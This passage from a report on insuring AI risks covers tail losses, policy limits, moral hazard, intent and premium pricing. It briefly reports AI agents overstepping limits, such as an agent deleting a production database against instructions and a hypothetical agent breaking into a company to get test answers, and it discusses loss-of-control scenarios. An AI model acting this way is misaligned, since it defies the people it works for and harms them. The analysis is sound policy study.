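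An insurer can't easily find out which of these cases applies. Under the $1 billion limit, the 4.4% of claims above $50 million account for 70% of the expected payment, but a sample of 20 claims has a 41% chance of including none that large. Twenty claims also give only a rough estimate of the tail index. The standard error is about 0.18, so an estimate of 0.8 is compatible with values from about 0.45 to 1.15. The average loss is finite only if the index is above 1, so 20 claims may not show whether it is finite.

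A heavy tail also undermines the law of large numbers, even when losses are independent. According to Trout and colleagues, regulators typically expect insurers to hold enough capital to survive a once-in-200-years loss. If the portfolio's 20 claims a year followed the Pareto distribution and the policies had no limits, the largest claim would exceed $32 billion in one year out of 200. Doubling the portfolio would raise that figure to $76 billion, so each new policy would make the insurer less safe. With a limit of $50 million per claim, 20 claims can't cost more than $1 billion.

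The tail index of 0.8 is invented, and insurers have far too few AI claims to estimate the real one. Real losses are finite, because there is only so much to lose. In practice, an "infinite" average means the average depends on the size of the largest possible loss, which nobody knows. Trout and colleagues say that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if little effort goes into controlling the largest ones, not that they already are.

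### One error and the same error repeated

The largest loss from a model error depends mostly on where the firm uses the system. If a refund chatbot can grant up to $500 at a time and answers 10,000 questions a year, it can give away at most $5 million a year, even if it gets every answer wrong. The firm could lower this maximum by having a person approve refunds above $100. A supplier's contract can also cap what the supplier will pay if its product fails.

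No such calculation is possible when a system addresses the public and its operator has no contract with the people it harms. In the Wolf River case, Google's search summaries allegedly showed customers the same invented lawsuit repeatedly. Wolf River's claim is over 100,000 times what the Canadian tribunal awarded the airline passenger. In both cases a system stated something false, but the cases differ in how many people saw the statement and how much each of them could cost the victim by acting on it.

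A firm can also sign contracts that don't cap its liability. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses with no maximum.

Losses from errors that injure people are even harder to limit. Trout and colleagues expect that wrongful-death suits over AI systems could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, because the defendants are rich and many of the dead were young. A hundred settlements of $10 million each would cost $1 billion. If one persistent fault in a chatbot led to all 100 deaths, an insurer might have to treat them as a single event.

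The same report argues that AI incidents are becoming rarer relative to use while the worst ones are becoming more expensive. Its index of incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while its index of use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over that period. The report warns that these data are noisy and cover only a few years. The evidence for rising severity is thinner, since it consists mainly of a few lawsuits, and a plaintiff's demand is not a measured loss. An insurer should still take the combination seriously, because fewer routine mistakes would reduce the number of claims without limiting the size of the largest.

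### What a model lets an attacker do

When an attacker manipulates a firm's own AI system, the system's permissions limit the loss. If an accounts agent can pay out no more than $200,000 a day, a thief who controls it can steal at most $6 million in 30 days. The insurer can check the daily limit before it sells the policy and require the firm to review payments weekly so that a theft doesn't run for a month.

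When an attacker uses a developer's model against other people, the loss depends on what the model enables the attacker to do, which can be a great deal. Trout and colleagues report that in November 2025 Anthropic caught Chinese state-backed hackers using its Claude model against dozens of targets, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work without human involvement. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company restricted access at first so that defenders could repair their systems.

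Defenders can use the same ability to reduce the largest possible loss. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. The largest possible loss from misuse therefore changes with each new model and each round of fixes, so an insurer's worst case may be different by the end of a one-year policy.

The largest losses would come from attacks on critical infrastructure and the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Nobody has caused a loss on this scale with AI, so estimates rely on other disasters. Trout and colleagues estimate that the September 11 attacks cost the United States about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, and that Covid-19 cost it about $20 trillion. These figures show how much a terrorist attack or a pandemic can cost, but not how likely AI is to cause one.

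Loss estimates also depend on which losses are counted. Lost lives and property account for only $56 billion of the $150 billion estimated for September 11, and most of the total is attributed to frightened people changing their behaviour. An insurer would pay for little of that indirect loss unless its policies covered lost business.

Liability law and policy exclusions can reduce the insurer's share further. Trout thinks developers would plausibly be liable for much of the damage from the catastrophes that experts fear. But he doubts that courts would hold them liable for harms from many interacting systems, because it would be hard to prove which system caused them. He also says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. A misuse disaster could therefore cost trillions of dollars without the developer's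 insurer paying anything.

### No agreed limit for misaligned behaviour

Experts do not agree even roughly on the largest loss from misaligned behaviour. At the low end, losses resemble any other operational loss. Trout and colleagues class the Replit agent's deletion of a production database as an alignment failure, and list deleted code among the everyday losses that a healthy insurance market should handle. The Hugging Face intrusion has not produced a large bill so far either. The closest figure to a price is Delangue's request for $100 million in computing capacity, which was a demand rather than a calculation of the damage.

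Other experts warn of something much worse, a loss of control in which no one can direct AI systems and there is no clear way to regain control. Some think this could end in human extinction. Trout collects some of their estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks that current AI relies on, put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. The two figures describe different events, and both are personal judgements that an actuary could not reproduce from data.

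Trout himself writes that there is little consensus on whether AI will soon cause major catastrophes. Some doubters also question the motives of the companies that warn of them. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or presenting its products as dangerous to make them seem more powerful. This is a reason to discount a developer's warnings, but scientists with nothing to sell give similar ones, and an insurer still has to estimate how large the worst loss could be.

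An insurer cannot resolve the disagreement by averaging the estimates. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the sceptics are right and the worst case is $1 billion, and a 10% chance that the worst case is $10 trillion. The weighted average is about $1 trillion, which is 1,000 times too high if the sceptics are right and a tenth of the true figure if they are wrong. If the insurer prepares for $1 billion, it has a 10% chance of underestimating the worst case by a factor of 10,000.

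Extinction does not affect the calculation, because nobody would be left to claim or to pay. Trout calls it commercially uninsurable but argues that reducing smaller catastrophes would also reduce the chance of extinction, to the extent that the two are correlated. This effect depends on whether the same safeguards prevent both. Losses from about $1 billion to many trillions are the difficult ones for an insurer, because survivors would have claims and there would not be enough money to pay them.

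### Limits on offer

Insurers' published limits for AI cover are small compared with these figures. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to a spokesman quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Armilla AI (2026), a specialist insurance firm backed by the Lloyd's market, announced in January that it would offer up to $25 million per organisation. The next month, *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (Chaucer and Armilla AI, 2026) described AI liability cover of $25 million or more, combined with a separate $10 million of cyber cover so that an AI loss would not use up the money available for a hack. Under the Pareto distribution above, about one claim in 13 would exceed $25 million and one in 23 would exceed $50 million.

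These limits may be enough for many firms that use AI in their own business, but they are far too low for the companies that develop the models. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person told the newspaper that the figure was significantly lower, and everyone it spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses. OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money, perhaps in a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* puts the funds OpenAI could draw on at roughly $60 billion. A captive can set this money aside for claims, but OpenAI still bears the whole loss if nobody else contributes.

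No comparable figure for Anthropic's cover is public, but Sellers reports that the company's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The Decoder reports that Anthropic was using internal resources to help fund the rest. Even $300 million, the disputed figure for OpenAI's cover, would have paid only a fifth of the settlement. The prospectus also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so this one is weaker evidence than the settlement.

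Insurers that specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential legal liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times. They have an interest in a high estimate, because they sell the cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs one of them, Testudo, says that the developers are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

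### How much private insurers could pay

Insurers have sold larger policies for other risks. Trout finds that the biggest property and liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several, but he concludes that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover in total. That is 400 times Munich Re's $50 million limit.

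In a more recent estimate from July 2026, Trout and colleagues consider the size of the event instead of one company's cover. They think catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. They class a loss above $50 billion as "societal-scale" and expect private insurers to cover almost none of it. The two estimates are compatible, but Trout is the main author of both, so neither independently confirms the other.

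American property and liability insurers have a combined surplus, the money left after subtracting what they expect to owe, of about $1.1 trillion, far more than $50 billion. But that money also has to cover claims on every house, car and factory they insure. Trout estimates from total premiums that the limits on their policies add up to between $30 trillion and $45 trillion, a rough figure that assumes a policy costs 2% to 3% of its limit. If insurers had to pay 2% to 4% of that total at once, their surplus would be gone, so they put only a small part of it behind any one risk.

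| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $25 million to $50 million | Published limits for AI cover |
| Up to $300 million (disputed) | OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks |
| $400 million to $500 million | Loss at one company that Aon's Kalinich thinks insurers could absorb |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement |
| About $20 billion | Most commercial cover one company can buy, according to Trout |
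| $50 billion | Start of the "societal" scale in Trout and colleagues |
| About $150 billion | Cost of the September 11 attacks to the United States |
| About $20 trillion | Cost of Covid-19 to the United States |

The gap between $50 million and $20 billion probably comes more from uncertainty than from a lack of money. Insurers have decades of experience with aircraft and nuclear plants, and they can inspect both against detailed standards. Trout and colleagues believe that insurers could offer firms that use AI agents billions of dollars of cover by 2030, but only if they cooperate on data and standards. Better data might close much of the gap, but losses above $50 billion would need another source of money, such as the state, even if the risk were well understood.

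Insurers call losses of a few hundred million dollars or more "catastrophic," while people who work on AI policy often use the word for what Trout and colleagues call societal-scale losses. An insurer that says it can cover catastrophic AI risks may therefore mean losses a thousandth the size of those its listener imagines.

### A capped policy and an uncapped loss

Losses from accidents, misuse and misalignment can all pass the insurer's test if the policy has a limit. An insurer with a $50 million aggregate limit owes $50 million whether the worst misaligned behaviour costs $100 million or $10 trillion, so it can sell the policy without deciding whether AI could cause human extinction.

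A policy limit caps the insurer's loss without reducing the harm. Suppose a firm with $100 million of assets and a $50 million policy causes $500 million of harm. The victims receive at most $150 million, leaving at least $350 million uncompensated. Whether a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes will still take care to prevent it is a question of moral hazard.

In the Pareto example, if no loss can exceed $1 trillion, the average harm per event is finite, at about $75 million. A policy with a $50 million limit would cover 9% of that harm, and one with a $1 billion limit 21%. A $20 billion limit, which Trout considers the most a company can buy, would cover 43%. With any of these limits, a firm could truthfully report that its insurance would pay more than 95% of its claims in full.

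When an error repeats, the insurer's payment also depends on how the policy counts claims. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to 10,000 customers, who lose $2,000 each, and the firm's policy has a $5 million limit and a $50,000 deductible, both per claim. If the policy treats the error as one claim, the insurer pays $5 million of the $20 million loss. If it treats each customer's loss as a separate claim, every claim is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. For a buyer worried about repeated errors, the definition of a claim can therefore matter as much as the limit.

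A small policy can still be useful to a large developer. Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell policies to the major AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors, because a policy shows that an outside party has assessed the risk and is willing to bear some of it. Insurers often test the system in simulations first, which amounts to an audit. But an insurer with a $50 million limit loses the same amount in a $60 million accident as in a $60 billion disaster, so it has no financial reason to pay to test for the larger one.

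## Checking for moral hazard and intent

Insurers expect some moral hazard in every line of business, because a firm with cover has less reason to spend money on preventing losses. But no insurer will knowingly cover a policyholder who wants the loss to happen. AI agents complicate the distinction between moral hazard and intent, because they can pursue a harmful goal that nobody at the insured firm chose.

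### What a precaution is worth to an insured firm

Suppose a firm in the portfolio of 1,000 can pay $3,000 a year to have its AI system monitored, which cuts the yearly chance of a $500,000 loss from 2% to 1%. The monitoring saves $5,000 a year on average, so an uninsured firm that weighs only average costs will buy it and come out $2,000 ahead. A fully insured firm won't, because the insurer pays for the loss either way.

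An insurer can lose a lot of money if it overlooks how insurance changes firms' behavior. If it bases its estimate on uninsured firms, all of which monitor their systems, it will expect ten claims a year from 1,000 policies. Once the firms have full cover and stop monitoring, it will receive about 20 claims and pay $10 million instead of $5 million.

| Firm's cover | Firm's share of a $500,000 loss | Yearly gain to the firm from monitoring | Worth $3,000? |
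|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| $300,000 deductible | $300,000 | $3,000 | Breaks even |
| $50,000 deductible | $50,000 | $500 | No |
| Full cover | $0 | $0 | No |
| Full cover, with $4,000 off the premium for verified monitoring | $0 | $4,000 | Yes |

A deductible restores the incentive to monitor only above $300,000, and a firm that bears more than 60% of every loss has bought little insurance. In practice the threshold is lower, because a policy rarely covers all of a firm's losses. If each incident also costs the firm $100,000 in lost customers, monitoring is worth buying once the deductible passes $200,000.

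Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two insurance law scholars, argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that a deductible is merely an absence of insurance. Trout calls this misleading, because people's behaviour does not change in proportion to their cover and even a small deductible can make them noticeably more careful. The table supports Abraham and Schwarcz's view for a firm that decides by calculation, though many small firms probably don't.

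A premium discount works immediately and does not leave the firm exposed. If the insurer can verify the monitoring, its expected claims fall by $5,000 per policy, so it can take $4,000 off the premium. The firm gains $1,000 after paying for the monitoring, and the insurer gains $1,000 less the cost of verification. Monitoring creates only $2,000 of net value per firm in this example, so verification that costs more than that is not worthwhile at any discount. The $5,000 test of the refund chatbot would be too expensive, but an automatic report from the monitoring software might cost almost nothing.

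The insurer can also make monitoring a condition of cover and check only the firms that claim. Investigating 20 firms a year at $5,000 each would cost $100,000, compared with $5 million for checking all 1,000. A firm that skipped the monitoring would bear the whole loss itself, at an average cost of $10,000 a year, so a firm that understood the condition would spend the $3,000 on monitoring. Firms that didn't understand it would learn they had broken it only when the insurer refused to pay.

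### Who wants the cover most

Moral hazard concerns what firms do after they buy cover, while adverse selection concerns which firms buy it. The best evidence on AI comes from a survey that the Geneva Association commissioned for Jia and colleagues. It covered 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions at businesses in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. Demand for cover was higher among firms that used generative AI more often and among those that had suffered severe failures with it. This held after controlling for firm size, country and industry. Frequent minor failures did not necessarily raise demand.

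Jia and colleagues see this as a sign of potential adverse selection. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 firms have had a severe failure and have a 4% yearly chance of a claim, while the other 800 have a 1.5% chance. The average is still 2%. If all 200 buy a policy but only half of the others do, the insurer expects 14 claims from 600 policies, costing $7 million, but collects only $6 million in premiums at $10,000 a policy.

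The insurer can avoid this shortfall by asking about past failures and charging $20,000 to firms that have had one and $7,500 to the rest. Adverse selection requires the buyer to know something that the insurer can't find out, and the survey does not show that buyers do. Insurers can ask how often a firm uses AI and check the answer against its bills. They would find it harder to learn about a failure that never became public, or about a firm's plan to give its agent access to payments next month.

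Demand can also come from more careful buyers. Trout cites research showing that people who buy more insurance against natural disasters tend to take more precautions, apparently because they worry more. A firm that has had a severe failure may have repaired its system and become more worried. Trout expects overconfident AI developers to buy less insurance than they should, which would leave the riskiest out of the pool. An insurer would have to compare later claims with what each firm disclosed to know which effect is stronger.

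### Neglect of testing and oversight

Nobody wants the harm that model error causes, so the only danger is ordinary neglect. An insured firm might not retest the model after the vendor updates it, or might let a tired employee approve 400 of the system's answers an hour. Jia and colleagues expect some policyholders to neglect their systems in this way and think insurers may struggle to check.

Insured firms still have reasons to be careful. They lose customers when their chatbots give bad advice, and developers gain an advantage by making their models more accurate. Trout concludes from the economic literature that insurance has less effect, good or bad, on accidents that harm a company's own customers, because careless companies already lose business. This pressure works only where customers can judge quality. A company that buys an AI system to screen loan applications may not discover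 for years that the system's decisions were wrong.

The incentive to prevent harm is weakest when the victim is a stranger. PocketOS suffered directly when its agent deleted its database, and would have had reason to avoid a repeat even with full cover. In the search-summary case, Wolf River was not Google's customer, so it could not respond to the error by taking its business elsewhere. According to Trout, moral hazard is usually greater in liability cover than in first-party cover, because people who suffer an accident themselves bear harms that money does not repair.

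Insurers also give small policyholders little attention. Trout reports from conversations with people in the industry that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention, while smaller ones get standard terms. The firms in the portfolio have $500,000 limits, so they could expect little more than a questionnaire.

### Harm that somebody intends

In misuse cases, the insurer first has to know who intended the harm. If a firm's owner instructs its AI agent to send customers false invoices, the firm has chosen the loss and cannot insure against repaying the customers. If a thief deceives the agent, the firm can still insure itself, as a householder can against burglary. Trout's statement that injurers cannot buy insurance for intentional attacks or misuse applies only to the owner who chose the harm.

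A developer whose customer misuses its model did not want the harm, but it decided which requests the model would refuse. Osborne and his six co-authors, three of whom work for companies in the Aioi insurance group, expect users to be liable for harm they cause by misusing AI. They add that some users, such as terrorists, could never pay and would not be deterred by a lawsuit, which raises the question of whether victims can recover damages from the developer. A developer insured against such claims has less reason to spend money on safeguards, so an insurer needs to test the safeguards itself.

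Attackers may respond to the insurance as well. Kidnappers who know that a family is insured can expect a larger ransom, and Trout notes the same concern about insurance against ransomware, which criminals use to lock a firm's data until it pays.

Protecting one firm may also send attackers to another. If a policyholder installs a filter against hidden instructions and thieves move on to a policyholder without one, the insurer's expected claims may not fall at all, and a discount for the filter would lose it money. If every policyholder installs one, the thieves have to work harder or target firms the insurer doesn't cover. An insurer therefore has more reason to require basic defences of all its policyholders than to give discounts to individual firms that install them.

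### Whose intent counts when an agent misbehaves

An AI agent that deletes a database against instructions, or breaks into another company to get the answers to a test, is acting toward a goal. A court would probably say that a person who did the same intended the result. Fortuity depends on the insured's standpoint, so the insurer has to decide whether the agent's goal counts as the insured's. There are at least three ways to approach this.

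One approach is to treat the agent as a defective product. Osborne and his co-authors explain that American law holds commercial sellers strictly liable for injuries from the foreseeable use of products with defects in their design, manufacture or accompanying information, so the victim need not prove carelessness. On this view, the agent's aim matters no more in law than the direction in which a faulty car swerves, and the loss is an accident for both the developer and the firm that deployed the agent. However, Jia and colleagues point out that the law has not yet settled how far software counts as a product.

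The product approach becomes difficult for the insurer when the developer knew about the defect. A manufacturer can insure against a fault it has not discovered, but not against the consequences of shipping one it knows will injure people. Most developers will be somewhere in between. If each firm using an agent has a 0.1% yearly chance of a misalignment claim, the loss is a remote accident for any one firm. But a developer with a million of these customers would expect about 1,000 claims a year. It would not want any of them, but it could predict the total well enough to budget for it.

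The agent can instead be compared to an employee. Employers are liable for harm that their staff wrongfully cause in the course of their work, and Osborne and his co-authors think courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents. There is also a precedent for insuring deliberate harm that comes from inside the insured firm. Employee-dishonesty cover pays an employer whose own staff steal from it. A bookkeeper may plan such a theft for years, but the loss is fortuitous from the employer's standpoint because the employer did not plan it.

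The terms of employee dishonesty insurance fit AI agents less well than human employees. Cover usually ends for a particular employee as soon as the employer learns that the employee has been dishonest. Copies of a model all run on the same weights, so if one misbehaves, an insurer could argue that they are all the same employee. A firm with 50 such agents might lose cover for all of them after one incident. Some policies also require that the employee meant to profit from the theft, and an agent that deletes a database gains nothing by it.

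Treating an AI agent as an employee carries another danger for the buyer, because the law often attributes an employee's knowledge to the company. An insurer might then argue that the company knew about the PocketOS deletion in advance because the agent did, even though its managers did not. A policy would need to make clear that only people's knowledge counts.

A third approach avoids both comparisons. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes that the law treat the development of the most advanced AI like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. A tiger has aims of its own, but a court doesn't need to decide what it intended when it bit someone. American law holds people who carry out abnormally dangerous activities liable for foreseeable harm even when they took reasonable care. To decide whether the loss was fortuitous, the insurer would ask what the keeper knew and whether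 he wanted the tiger to bite.

Judging intent by what a firm's managers knew is the most workable approach for an insurer, because an adjuster can find that out from emails and test reports but has no reliable way of establishing an agent's state of mind. Under this approach, misaligned behaviour is fairly clearly fortuitous for a firm that deployed the agent in good faith, but not for one that had already seen the same behaviour and kept using the agent without doing anything about it. For the agent's developer, fortuity is a matter of degree.

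### The developer's own choices

A developer trains the system that later causes the loss, whereas a householder has no influence over how a burglar was brought up. The developer chooses what to reward in training, how long to test, and when to release the model.

Suppose a developer can delay a release by three months for more testing, which would cut the chance of a $1 billion loss from 3% to 1%. The delay would cost it $15 million in sales and save $20 million in expected losses. A developer that would have to pay the whole $1 billion itself should wait, but one with full cover at a fixed premium should release the model now. A resulting loss might look like an accident, even though the insured's business decision had tripled its likelihood.

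Competition can have the same effect without any insurance. If a rival would use the three months to take customers worth $50 million, the developer loses by waiting even though it bears the whole risk. Trout argues that developers are in such a race, and that it especially discourages research on rare disasters because such research wins few customers. His evidence is press reports from 2024 and 2025 that leading companies had rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey does not show how much testing would be enough, but it suggests that the commercial pressure is real.

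A discount would not be enough to make a developer wait in such a race. Waiting would save the insurer $20 million, so it can't offer a larger discount than that, but the developer would lose $50 million. The insurer could make the testing a condition of cover, but this would work only if the developer needed the policy. If every developer had to meet the same condition, the rival would have to wait too and would no longer gain the $50 million.

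### Firms that cannot pay

Even an uninsured firm can be careless about a loss it could never pay for. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Suppose the developer has only $400 million in assets. A $1 billion judgment would cost it $400 million and bankrupt it, so extra testing saves it 2% of $400 million, or $8 million. That is less than the $15 million cost of the delay, so the developer releases the model without the extra testing. Once a company is bankrupt, as Noema observes, further harm makes no difference to its finances.

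The problem also affects small firms in the portfolio. Monitoring costs $3,000 but would save a firm with $100,000 in assets only $1,000 a year, so the firm would not pay for it even without insurance. Full cover therefore can't make the firm less careful about this risk, and insurance with a discount for verified monitoring would make it safer.

However, such a firm has little reason to buy the policy. At a 3% risk, $1 billion of cover would cost the developer with $400 million at least $30 million, while its own expected loss without cover is only $12 million. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that companies were careless because they could not pay for the harm, and evidence that compulsory cover helped.

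In theory, however, precautions are in effect cheaper for a nearly bankrupt firm, because the money it spends on them might otherwise have gone to victims, so the firm may even take too many. The effect is weak when the chance of harm is small, so it offers little reassurance about rare disasters.

To see how far the problem applies to AI developers, Trout asked whether each could survive a $20 billion liability. He thought Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, since their net assets are in the hundreds of billions. He thought most AI start-ups could not, though Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money if their investors stayed confident. He used valuations from early 2025 of about $60 billion for Anthropic and $300 billion for OpenAI. Both companies have grown a great deal since, so a loss of that size probably threatens them less, though they are no better able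 to pay for one of several trillion dollars.

He concluded, contrary to his earlier work, that inability to pay is not the main reason developers take too little care. He doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is an intuition, not evidence, about a few unusually ambitious people, and it is less convincing for the many smaller firms that build products on other companies' models and have few assets.

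A government rescue can have the same effect as bankruptcy. If a developer expects the state to save it after a disaster, or to pay for the emergency response, part of the cost again falls on somebody else. Trout thinks a rescue becomes more likely as politicians come to see the industry as vital to national security.

### Whether insurers make firms safer

Insurers can act as private regulators by inspecting policyholders, setting safety standards and charging careless firms more. Scholars disagree about how often this outweighs moral hazard. Trout, whose work is the most detailed on AI, holds that insurance can reduce harm only where firms were already taking too little care, and that the result then depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the market. He expects the best results when a specialist insurer, or a mutual owned by its policyholders, sells large policies against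 rare disasters that harm outsiders.

The evidence he collects fits this pattern, though much of it comes from case studies. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on the results. In studies of pollution, insurance sometimes made frequent small releases worse but appeared to reduce large ones, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. In car insurance, safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, and they then became a further 30% safer.

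Trout is now a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that helps insurers price AI risks and provides cover. He completed this research before joining, and AIUC did not pay for it. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist), which he wrote with AIUC's co-founder and its chief executive, makes the optimistic case more briefly and also promotes the company's work.

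Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, reached the opposite conclusion in an August 2025 paper, which they summarise in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025). Their main evidence comes from cyber insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow, hoping that insurers would identify the best defences and reward firms for using them. The market grew, but most insurers still set premiums by a company's revenue and industry.

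Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurers struggle to control moral hazard mainly because it is costly to find out how secure a firm is. Insurers send long questionnaires, but a firm can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it forgot to switch it on for some old accounts. Attackers also change their methods, and a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder to assess than ordinary computer systems, and cite an Accenture survey in which only 20% of companies were confident that they could secure their generative AI models. They want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers to do so.

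Applied to the monitoring example, their claim is that verification costs more than the $2,000 it could save. A premium based on revenue stays the same whether or not the firm spends the $3,000, so a fully insured firm doesn't spend it.

Trout's reply, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), concedes much of this history but says that cyber insurers have begun to solve the problem. They now continuously scan policyholders' systems for weaknesses instead of relying only on yearly questionnaires, and they have agreed on a few defences that every policyholder must have. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

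The two accounts can be reconciled, because cyber insurers seem to have raised the minimum standard without rewarding firms for exceeding it. A similar minimum would help with model errors at ordinary firms, and automatic checks could keep its cost down. It would do less to prevent misaligned behaviour, because nobody yet has a short list of defences known to work.

Trout also defends crude premiums, arguing that a premium that rises with a firm's size or use of AI discourages the firm from taking on more risk, even if the premium ignores how carefully it works. If a firm's premium doubles when it doubles the number of tasks it gives its agent, it will think harder about whether to add those tasks. But two firms with the same number of tasks would pay the same premium even if one had removed its agent's access to payments.

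Insurers may also prefer to reduce liability instead of harm. Suppose an insurer can spend $2,000 a year on lawyers who halve the chance that the firm has to compensate its victims. The insurer saves the same $5,000 as it would from $3,000 of monitoring, and the lawyers are cheaper, but the victims are harmed as often as before. Trout accepts that something like this has happened in cyber insurance, where lawyers provided by insurers have stopped investigators from giving policyholders their findings, for fear of creating evidence of negligence. The firms then learned less from their own breaches.

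Competition further weakens an insurer's incentive to make its clients safer. Abraham and Schwarcz point out that when an insurer helps a client become safer, a rival can offer that client a lower premium and take the benefit. If an insurer spends $6,000 on training that saves it $5,000 a year, it loses money unless the client stays for a second year. Trout accepts the point and prefers concentrated insurance markets partly for this reason. But he warns that where courts judge carelessness by the industry's usual practice, a dominant insurer may want to keep that practice undemanding, since a higher standard would make more of its policyholders liable.

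According to Jia and colleagues, Li and Faure (2025) expect insurability to improve if the law defines AI, sets firms' obligations and lets courts presume in some circumstances that a system was defective or caused the harm. They expect such rules to reduce uncertainty, moral hazard and adverse selection. Such a presumption would make the $2,000 spent on lawyers in the example less effective, and a legal duty to keep logs would give insurers records to check before selling a policy. Jia and colleagues add that some recent AI regulations may make insurance harder.

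Trout would go further and make developers liable for certain catastrophes without proof of fault. He and his critics both support transparency requirements, but transparency alone creates no claims. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that California's September 2025 law makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards, whereas an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, focused on liability for harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), a response to a draft report for the state, argues that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause unless they are liable for it.

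Insurers can impose conditions only on firms they cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes American insurers as "regulating by withdrawal", because they are removing AI risks from their policies instead of setting standards for covering them. A firm that loses cover bears its own losses again, which removes the moral hazard. But it also loses the discount and the inspection, and if it can't pay for the harm it might cause, it has little reason to take the precautions they encouraged.

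## Pricing the cover

An insurer that worries about a risk can charge more for it instead of refusing it. The last of the five tests is whether enough firms will pay the price. A premium has four parts:

premium = (expected loss + ambiguity loading + cost of capital) ÷ (1 − expense share)

The ambiguity loading covers uncertainty in the estimate, and the cost of capital is the return investors want on money they could lose in a bad year. In the running example, expenses take 30% of the premium, so the insurer divides the sum of the other parts by 0.7.

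### Paying for a bad year

Premiums that cover claims in an average year aren't enough in a bad one, so an insurer also needs capital, money of its own that it can use when claims exceed premiums. Most of it comes from shareholders. The insurer keeps it in safe investments, but the shareholders want a higher return than those investments pay, because they could lose all of it in one bad year. Suppose they want an extra 8% a year.

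Regulators set the minimum capital an insurer must hold, usually enough to survive a once-in-200-years loss. The European Union's Solvency II rules require a 99.5% chance of staying solvent over the next 12 months. If claims in the portfolio of 1,000 firms are independent, more than 32 firms will claim in fewer than one year in 200. The insurer must therefore be able to pay 32 claims, or $16 million. At 8%, holding that capital costs $1.28 million a year, or about $1,300 a policy.

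The price is much higher if the insurer also covers the common shock, the 1% yearly chance that a shared model fails and all 1,000 firms claim. The standard covers a 1-in-100-year loss, so the insurer must hold $500 million in capital. At 8%, this costs $40 million a year, or $40,000 a policy.

| Part of the premium, per policy | Shock excluded | Shock included |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $14,900 |
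| Cost of capital at 8% | $1,300 | $40,000 |
| Total before expenses | $11,300 | $54,900 |
| Premium with expenses at 30% | $16,100 | $78,400 |

Both capital figures are slightly too high, because the insurer could use the premiums to pay some of the claims. The $78,400 price may also overstate expenses, which need not rise in proportion to capital. If expenses stayed at the $4,300 in the original $14,300 premium, the price would be $59,200. Either way, nearly three-quarters of the price before expenses pays for capital that the insurer will probably never use.

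A firm that accepts an exclusion for the shock saves more than $43,000 a year before expenses and takes back a risk that costs $4,900 a year on average. Most firms would accept that trade. Trout and colleagues recommend such an exclusion, at least for now, for failures of the companies that supply the models. But they warn that an insurer can enforce it only by showing that the fault lay in the model and not in the firm's own engineering, for example by running the same request on the bare model. An insurer that can't show this ends up covering the shock, so it has charged $16,100 for cover priced at $78,400.

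The price also depends heavily on how many firms would claim together. If a tenth of them claimed in a shock year, the insurer would need only $50 million of capital, and the price before expenses would be about $14,400.

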